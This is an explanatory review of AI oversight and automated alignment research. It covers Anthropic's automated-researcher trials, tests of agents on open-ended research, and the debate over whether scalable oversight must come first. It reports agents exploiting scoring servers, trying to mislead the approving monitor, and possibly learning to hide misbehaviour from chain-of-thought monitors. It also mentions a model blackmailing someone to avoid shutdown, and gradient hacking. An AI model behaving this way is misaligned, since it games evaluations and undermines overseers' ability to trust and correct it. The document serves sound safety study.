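The attack also suggests that a monitor of single trajectories could miss projects divided among many agents. Hundreds of agents took part, and some contributed only a small experiment or a file. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the larger projects only by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. A monitor would have to do something similar across many trajectories at once, while the agents were still running.

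If the alerts become rarer, it will be hard to tell whether models are behaving better or concealing misbehaviour better, because OpenAI now uses the incidents it catches to build tests and improve its models. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

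## Experiments in automating alignment research

Developers also use automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. Anthropic published two large trials of AARs in April and August 2026, and in both the agents' task was to raise a numerical score. Another group gave similar agents open research questions with no such score, and the agents did much worse.

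### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the weak-to-strong problem, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student had to learn which of two chatbot responses was better. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR) on test comparisons whose labels they couldn't see.

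Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could train models and analyse results. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. They could also send their students' predictions, as often as they liked, to a separate server that returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. In five more days the agents reached 0.97, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

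The agents had advantages over the researchers. They began with the researchers' code, and they could invent methods, while the researchers had only tuned existing ones. Unlimited submissions let the agents keep whatever happened to do well on the test, so their result of 0.97 is probably too high. Still, the best method also did well on mathematics problems that the agents had not worked on, so luck can't explain most of the gain.

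The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight of some training examples. A second team of nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly versions of self-training. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, this team reached almost three times the human score, which means a PGR of just under 0.69.

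In early tests, more detailed guidance made agents do worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did less well than agents that planned their own work, which tended to test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to poor results, because many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work. These findings come from development runs and from one team in each condition, so they are suggestive at best.

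### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the weak model's labels:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak model's label is for each comparison. The estimate depends on the weak model's confidence, the strength and consistency of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
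3. Combine the label with the strong model's preference to get the probability that each response is better.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with the trained model's predictions in place of the untrained model's preferences.

Step 2 has no true labels to check against, so the method estimates the error rates that best explain the weak model's labels.

Suppose the strong model puts a probability of 0.7 on response A, but the weak model labels response B as better. If the weak model is right 80% of the time on comparisons like this one, Bayes' rule gives

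$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

The method then favours the weak model's choice, B. If the weak model is right only 55% of the time, the probability is 0.66, and the method favours A.

Much of the useful information therefore comes from the strong model itself, as in label-free elicitation. Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early label-free method.

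### Transfer to new tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested two of the best chat methods on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

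The researchers also tried the five-step method above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only to choose A or B in a single token, and suspect that letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.

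The production test covered a single method, so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* slightly overstates the finding when it reports that the results "vanished in production". Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested in production. The null result fits the researchers' warning that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

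The agents also exploited the scoring. Some exploits used accidental patterns in the data to predict labels, and others used the scoring server itself. The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. The researchers disqualified entries in which they found exploits, and used only the chat task for the main search because the other two tasks were easier to exploit.

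### Ten measurable failures

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents less access to the scoring. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (siding with a user's stated belief over the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

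For each fault, other agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
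4. A separate program tested the trained model and returned its scores.

Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the agent had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress and is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average.

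According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. This test was less strict for some faults than for others. For power seeking, for example, it used other games from a benchmark the agents had already been working on.

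Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated auditing tool, in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so it was important to use several different tests.

The safer models were probably somewhat worse at other things. The study rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but its tests could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. An appendix to an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

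The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Neither version gives a reason, but other wording changes also make the claims more modest. In the earlier text, an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. The later text refers to benchmarks chosen in advance, which is more accurate because fallible people chose them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

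Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience, had written a paper on one of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. For each of the seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The study acknowledges that the researchers and the agents weren't compared under the same conditions. The researchers submitted a written plan and couldn't run it, see the score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts for each fault. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The scoring also puts untested plans at a disadvantage, because a lack of improvement on a single benchmark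 reduces the whole score to zero.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six human researchers. But the 20% is the average of the human proposals, and the agents' best method was only "20% better" than the best human proposal. Whether that means percent or percentage points, the best human proposal must have closed well over half of the gap. Both it and the agents' best method were based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

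Agents can probably try far more ideas than the researchers could for the same money. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. Giving five agents five different human proposals also made no difference. This seems to conflict with the April study, in which varied starting directions helped a lot. The reason may be that well-known faults already have good published remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, and their scores still rose.

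### Training a stronger model

In the main experiment, the agents were much more capable than the models they trained. Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the one that worries people, in which Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in Petri's scores, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

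This is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The audit covered only the ten faults, while a production model has to behave well in many other ways.

### Suspected cheating

A monitoring model flagged suspected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August study, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had only rerun an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The others included attempts to imitate a benchmark's format in the training data or to mislead the model that approved methods. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

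The true rate could be higher because the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied partly on their chains of thought. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning, but acknowledges that future models may not. The figure is also weak evidence of whether agents have become more honest since April, because the second study gave them fewer opportunities to cheat.

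### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research tasks without a score. The agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

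One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model usually handles. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. It could delegate tasks to other agents and ask several AI tools to review its drafts.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

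The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents gave up on the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that there was no signal to detect. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "highly non-scientific".

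The AI reviews that the agents commissioned raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and over 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents spent less than half of their model-use budget. However, they reported their negative results honestly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

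A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software produced most of the same failures, although this agent found real data to work with. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on early ideas.

Two papers are a very small sample, and only the first is close to alignment research. The reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI isn't imminent. These biases might matter for a borderline paper, but both reviewers gave clear rejections and described specific flaws in the reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which could do better.

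### What the score replaced

Anthropic's August study and the two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in underlying ability can't explain why the agents succeeded in one study and failed in the other.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's agents could rely on a score instead of making many judgments themselves. If an agent trains a model for 30 minutes and the score doesn't improve, it should try something else. It doesn't have to decide whether the question still matters or whether the evidence is strong enough, because people settled those matters when they chose the faults and the benchmarks. The researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 responses by hand before accepting each benchmark.

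The agents that wrote papers had to make these decisions themselves. They could learn from the reviews that a draft was poor, and often why, but not which new direction would be better. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply a reward for training better researchers, but they can't say whether theirs was reliable. It reviewed only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

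Other differences probably contributed. Anthropic's agents worked in teams on short experiments, and their task was to improve on an untrained model, which is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for a lack of research taste. That seems plausible when each attempt takes half an hour and a program can check which ones worked, but much less so when someone has to read every result.

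*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three automated alignment projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics often missed the point of the task and that agents sometimes cheated openly, in ways that were hard to predict. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed mistaken impressions.

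### Whether PGR measures the right problem

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike cites PGR as a reason to think that agents can work on scalable oversight even if they handle fuzzy tasks badly. A commenter called this a "type error", arguing that researchers can calculate PGR but it doesn't reflect the hard problem they want to study. The comment gives no further argument, but the April study offers some support for the objection.

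Calculating PGR requires true labels, which people don't have in the problem PGR is meant to represent. The agents' methods trained the student without true labels, but each submission returned a score based on them, and the agents used these scores for hundreds of hours to choose and improve their methods. The search therefore had much better supervision than the weak teacher could provide. People who supervise a model that outperforms them would have to choose a method without seeing its score.

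The transfer tests come closer to that situation because the agents had chosen the methods on a different task. PGR in these tests ranged from below zero to 0.94, and the production test showed no clear gain. Even in these tests, the researchers could adjust the settings.

A small model's mistakes may also differ from those of human experts. A stronger model can often recognise the small model's errors, and the method with five steps depends on this. But a strong model may have learned the experts' mistakes from their writing. Suppose A is the wrong answer in the earlier example, and an expert who is usually right 80% of the time also chooses it. The same calculation now gives

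$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90$$

The method would train the student to be 90% confident in the wrong answer. An experiment with a small, error-prone teacher may never reveal this weakness, even if the performance gap recovered (PGR) is very high.

PGR is still useful for comparing methods, and a method that can't overcome a small model's obvious mistakes is unlikely to cope with subtler ones. Researchers could make the test more realistic by choosing teachers whose mistakes the student shares. They could also withhold all scores until the agents commit to a method. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which addresses part of the problem.

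Anthropic hopes a weak-to-strong method that works in many areas could be used to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as the quality of a research plan. To calculate the PGR for that task, researchers would need reliable labels for good and bad plans, which experts who share a misconception couldn't supply.

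## Whether automated alignment research depends on scalable oversight

Anthropic's trials gave AI agents a fault to correct and a score to raise, but many people hope that agents will eventually do most alignment research. Researchers would first build an AI system about as good at this research as today's researchers, and make sure that it is aligned. That system would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next, and so on up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. People would have to solve alignment themselves only for the first system.

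Somebody still has to judge the alignment research that AI agents produce, so researchers disagree about whether automating this research can work without better methods of scalable oversight.

### Aligning each system with the help of the last

Bowkis and colleagues number the systems, starting with Agent 0. In each round, many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each agent can do the research needed to align its successor, as long as the successor is only slightly more capable.

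Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something similar in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, he wants increasingly automated research to "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs", meaning structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In Patel's summary of his view (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution.

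The companies' plans are less definite than this may suggest. Geoffrey Irving, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told interviewer Tom Reed that all the companies combine character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in a post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted by Singh in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*).

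### The argument that oversight must come first

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment research includes hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. Training agents on human approval for these tasks teaches them to make errors that people miss.
3. Developers can't safely find those errors by deploying a system and seeing what goes wrong.
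4. Before relying on agents for these tasks, developers therefore need either better supervision or a reliable way to predict how skill generalises from easier tasks.

Such tasks include deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one, and choosing which lines of research deserve more people and computing power. At first, human researchers would still make these decisions, while agents ran experiments and searched for misbehaviour. Later, the agents would invent their own research methods and metrics and write the safety assessments themselves. People would then act like a funding body, reading the results and allocating money.

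Reviewers' approval can mislead even when training on it has greatly improved the work. Suppose a typical research report contains 20 errors, of which reviewers would notice 15. Training on their approval removes 14 of those 15 but none of the other five. The report now contains only six errors, but reviewers will miss five of them, so a favourable review is no evidence that those five are absent.

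Training could also increase the number of hidden errors if it rewards whatever persuades reviewers. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. This evidence concerns cheating rather than honest mistakes, so it supports the premise only indirectly.

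Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that saves a test for scheming under the file name `scheming_test.py`, from which the model being tested could learn the test's purpose. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never think to check for it. Agents write much faster than people, so reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

Later experiments are a good way to correct shared mistakes in physics, where researchers can test most hypotheses, but they work less well in psychology, where firm tests are harder. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

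The argument leaves developers two options. They can use scalable oversight, or they can rely on skill generalising from tasks that people judge well to tasks that people judge badly. But developers can't measure whether skill has generalised to a task that people judge badly, so without a very good theory of generalisation, the second option also requires oversight.

### Leike's answer

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he doesn't think this has to rule it out. His main reason is that people don't need to align superintelligence themselves, only to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Researchers should be able to understand the model's work because alignment is their own field. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, he argues,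 a system at their level could too.

He also thinks much of the work can proceed with metrics. Besides performance gap recovered (PGR) and automated auditing, he mentions automated red-teaming for AI control, the effort to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. In red-teaming, an attacker tries to defeat the safeguards, so researchers can count how often it succeeds.

Leike suggests several ways to handle work that still calls for research taste. Developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let them try many ideas and keep the most interesting findings. They could also ask models to replicate the important results many times. Even if all of this failed, automating the engineering would still let human researchers get far more done.

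Leike bases some of his optimism on recent experience. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, it had passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. These facts show that the models save researchers a lot of work, but they are little help in determining whether a model can judge when a result is safe to rely on.

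There is better evidence that developers can correct misbehaviour once they find it. Leike reports that agentic misalignment, such as a model blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The team had added some example answers, training prompts and data for the reward model. If new faults keep appearing in mild forms first, developers may be able to correct them one generation at a time. This somewhat weakens the premise that developers can't learn safely by trial and error.

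His workarounds are less convincing for errors that people share. Replicating a result protects against chance, but a flaw in the experiment's design will affect every replication. Choosing the best of many findings also requires someone who can recognise which is best. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions, the agents pursued weak ideas despite receiving plenty of criticism.

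AI agents may also not reach human level in every research skill at once. They already write code much faster than people but are worse at choosing research directions. By the time their judgement matches a good researcher's, they may be far ahead in other skills, and their work may no longer be easy to follow. Leike acknowledges that current methods will stop working the same way once people can't understand what models do, but he expects people to have handed most of the problem to trustworthy automated researchers by then.

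### Pfau's objections

Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute replied in a comment on Leike's essay. He too is optimistic that AI will soon speed up alignment research, but he thinks Leike overlooks how the AI's errors would spread. Pfau later co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the two criticisms are not independent.

His first concern is that if copies of one model did most of the research in a field, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and few independent critics would remain. Science doesn't depend on every researcher having good judgement, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work.

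Leike agreed that this is worth worrying about. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can adjust their instructions to the models to avoid correlated errors. That should work for errors people notice, such as routinely testing too few models, but it offers little protection against bad arguments that both the reviewers and the models accept.

Pfau also argued that even routine coding involves many decisions that take judgement, so nobody can check them all separately. Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much. He is probably right about the average decision, but leaving out five failed runs matters much more than choosing the colours of a graph, and knowing which decisions to check takes judgement. Leike himself called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of automated alignment.

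Pfau and Leike also disagreed about whether training data from people will be enough. Pfau argued that human writing currently helps models connect checkable work with good judgement, for example by pairing proofs with explanations. He expected this help to fade as models go beyond what people can do, and training to rely more on people's preferences. Leike answered that a human-level system doesn't have to generalise far beyond people, because developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same job. Going beyond human level would be a task for the automated researcher.

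This is a good answer for the first system in the chain if the researchers' own judgement is sound. It gives no assurance about later systems, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to become hardest to judge.

Pfau's last objection was that the agents might develop research taste that is good but inscrutable. Experienced scientists often know which projects will succeed without being able to explain why. An agent that produces many papers' worth of research in a week could acquire such instincts quickly. Developers would then have to let the agent steer the research by instincts they can't inspect, or restrict it and lose much of its speed.

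### How correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment

A useful safety assessment has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the systems given a 1% risk of scheming are scheming. It also has to show that the risk is low. If the next agent will do research too, the assessment should estimate whether people will be able to judge that research.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways an assessment can go wrong. A study may reach a false conclusion that nobody catches, or people may combine sound studies badly. The second error can occur even when every study states its uncertainty correctly.

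Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new agent isn't scheming. If the agent is scheming, each study has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, and that there is a 5% chance that it is false. If it is false, every study misses the scheming. The probability that all ten are misleading is then at least 5%, almost 500,000 times higher, even though each study on its own is as reliable as before.

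The effect on the assessment depends on how likely scheming seemed beforehand. The table assumes a 20% chance before any studies, and studies that never raise a false alarm:

| Favourable studies | All miss scheming, independent errors | All miss scheming, shared assumption | Remaining risk, independent errors | Remaining risk, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
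| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 0.008% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 0.000003% | 1.2% |

Ten studies that share the assumption provide slightly weaker evidence than two independent ones. Another hundred studies of the same kind would hardly change the 1.2%. Research that halved the chance of the assumption being false would halve the remaining risk, so it would be more useful than all hundred. But developers can only do that research if they know about the assumption.

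In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers all assume that agents' behavior is explained by the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned from text. Papers can also share errors because copies of one model wrote them, the same reward model was used to train those copies, or the human reviewers have the same blind spots.

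Comparing papers in pairs can miss such a connection. Suppose two studies each have an independent 50% chance of being misleading, and a third is misleading exactly when the first two are both misleading or both sound. Any two of the three appear independent, but all three are misleading a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if all three were independent.

Connections can also appear suddenly. Many studies might reasonably assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training, an ability called gradient hacking. If a later agent learns to do it, all of those studies could become unreliable at once.

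Having an agent pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose a variation in which an agent produces a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent reads only these studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the score is based on how well it does. People would have less to read, but a high score wouldn't show that the original conclusions were true, because a good summary of mistaken research would also score well.

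### Why existing protocols don't solve this

Most oversight protocols split a hard question into parts that a person can judge. Some parts of a safety assessment will still be fuzzy, such as the relevance of an experiment to Agent N+1. Splitting the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

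Combining the parts into an overall judgment is a separate problem. Ordinary debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part holds, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other. In the example above, ten reviewers could each correctly judge that one study has a 20% chance of missing scheming. A protocol that multiplied their answers as if they were independent would produce a result that is far too confident.

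Prover–estimator debate partly addresses this problem, because the estimator can specify how its probabilities depend on each other. But nobody has shown that training would produce an estimator that models these dependencies well, especially when the human judges don't know about them. Irving co-wrote both the prover–estimator proposal and the paper by Bowkis and colleagues.

Safety engineers have a related tool, the Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how uncertain claims affect each other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such techniques may help. A network would easily handle an assumption that someone had written down, but like the estimator, it can include only the connections its builders have thought of.

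So scalable oversight in its present form isn't enough to make the plan safe. This weakens the case for finishing the existing research on debate or similar methods and then automating the rest. If the dependence argument is right, developers need a kind of oversight that doesn't exist yet.

### Trusting the researcher instead of the research

People can also rely on work they haven't checked if they have good reason to trust how it came about. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines the process that produced it.

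The dependence argument applies most directly to output-focused evaluation. If reviewers can't recognise a bad safety assessment, asking them to read more carefully won't help much. Process-focused evaluation might avoid this problem. Developers could test an agent on past projects with known results, study how it was trained and read its reasoning while that remains informative. But they would still have to make a difficult judgement about whether good performance on past projects generalises to new ones.

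Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) is about when developers could defer to AI systems instead of continuing to check them. Leike's standard suggests one answer, which is when people trust a model more than themselves. The model wouldn't have to be perfect, because human researchers would also make mistakes in its place. This challenges the last step of the dependence argument, because developers may not need to supervise every hard task well if they can show that the model does such tasks better than they do.

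That comparison is fair for ordinary errors, but a lower average error rate could come with a higher risk that every assessment is wrong at once. Suppose human teams make serious mistakes in 10% of assessments, independently of one another, while copies of an agent make them in only 5%, but always together. Three human teams would all be wrong in about one case in a thousand, while three copies of the agent would all be wrong in one case in 20. Human teams share some mistakes too, so the real difference would be smaller. Anyone deciding whether to defer would need to know how much the errors overlap as well as how common they are.

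### Three kinds of alignment work

The dependence argument may also apply to some kinds of alignment research and not others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into three:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments once someone has decided what to aim for.
- **Conceptual research** works out what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
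- **Direct work** makes a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

He classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although today the same people often do both. By this division, people did much of the conceptual work by choosing the faults and the tests, and Anthropic's agents then did empirical and direct work. The agents' success therefore provides little evidence about the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

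Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to become automated without special effort, because it needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because no reliable signal shows what counts as progress. He agrees that some of the most important work is hard to check, but thinks much of the other work can go ahead without solving that problem.

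His essay also raises a problem for Leike's reliance on metrics. Developers may be better at designing training that makes a system aligned than at measuring whether it is. If so, optimizing a system for the best available alignment score could make it less aligned than following their best guess about how to train it, and developers who trusted the score would see only an improvement.

He thinks good direct work could make a system entirely safe, but that people would struggle to be confident of this without better conceptual research. With each new generation of systems, they would have to ask again whether the methods still worked. He therefore thinks the main purpose of empirical and direct work is to prevent catastrophe for long enough to automate conceptual research. Automated alignment research thus seems to depend partly on scalable oversight. Agents can do much useful alignment work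 under existing forms of supervision, but deciding that the next, more capable system is safe depends on judgements that those forms don't make reliable.

### Whether people could solve the problem at all

Leike claims that human-level automated researchers can align superintelligence if people could. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects that condition, at least for people working within anything like today's institutions. In a debate with Irving at a conference in August 2026, he described aligning superintelligent systems as "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). Irving raised his hand to show strong disagreement.

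If Yudkowsky is right, automated researchers who work much like people could fail for the same reasons. Better oversight would help them recognise bad solutions but might not help them find a good one. They could still outperform human institutions if they were faster or better coordinated, so his claim doesn't rule out the plan by itself.

How hard superalignment is and whether oversight is needed are separate questions. Irving, for example, strongly disagrees that superalignment is out of reach, yet he co-wrote the paper arguing that automated research could go badly wrong without better methods of judging it.

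### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could test much of the dependence argument before anyone builds a superhuman system:

| Claim | Who doubts it | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| People systematically misjudge important parts of alignment research | Leike doubts that this matters much at human level | Ask experts to judge finished projects whose results they don't know, and see whether they make the same mistakes |
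| Training on approval leaves errors that people miss | Leike thinks data from human researchers may be enough | Train an agent on non-experts' approval, then have experts count the errors that the non-experts missed |
| Trial and error comes too late | Leike expects gradual progress with each generation | Record which serious faults get past assessments before release, and whether they first appear in a mild form |
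| Better supervision or predictable generalisation must come first | Leike doubts it, and Cotton-Barratt's division limits it to part of the work | Test whether agents trained with present methods draw sound conclusions from past research with known outcomes |

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments. In one, researchers would give agents the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project and compare how well agents and people continued it. In another, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with help from AI, tried to find them. They also suggest testing agents on sets of correlated events, which would show directly whether the agents can combine evidence that isn't independent.

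Irving says that most follow-up experiments on scalable oversight have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. If such an argument appeared in 5% of debates, a study of 20 debates would, by chance, contain none about 36% of the time. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

Completed projects can reveal mistakes that experts share, but even a large experiment with them wouldn't show what happens when an agent can do research that no person can evaluate. Developers would still need some reason to expect the results to carry over.
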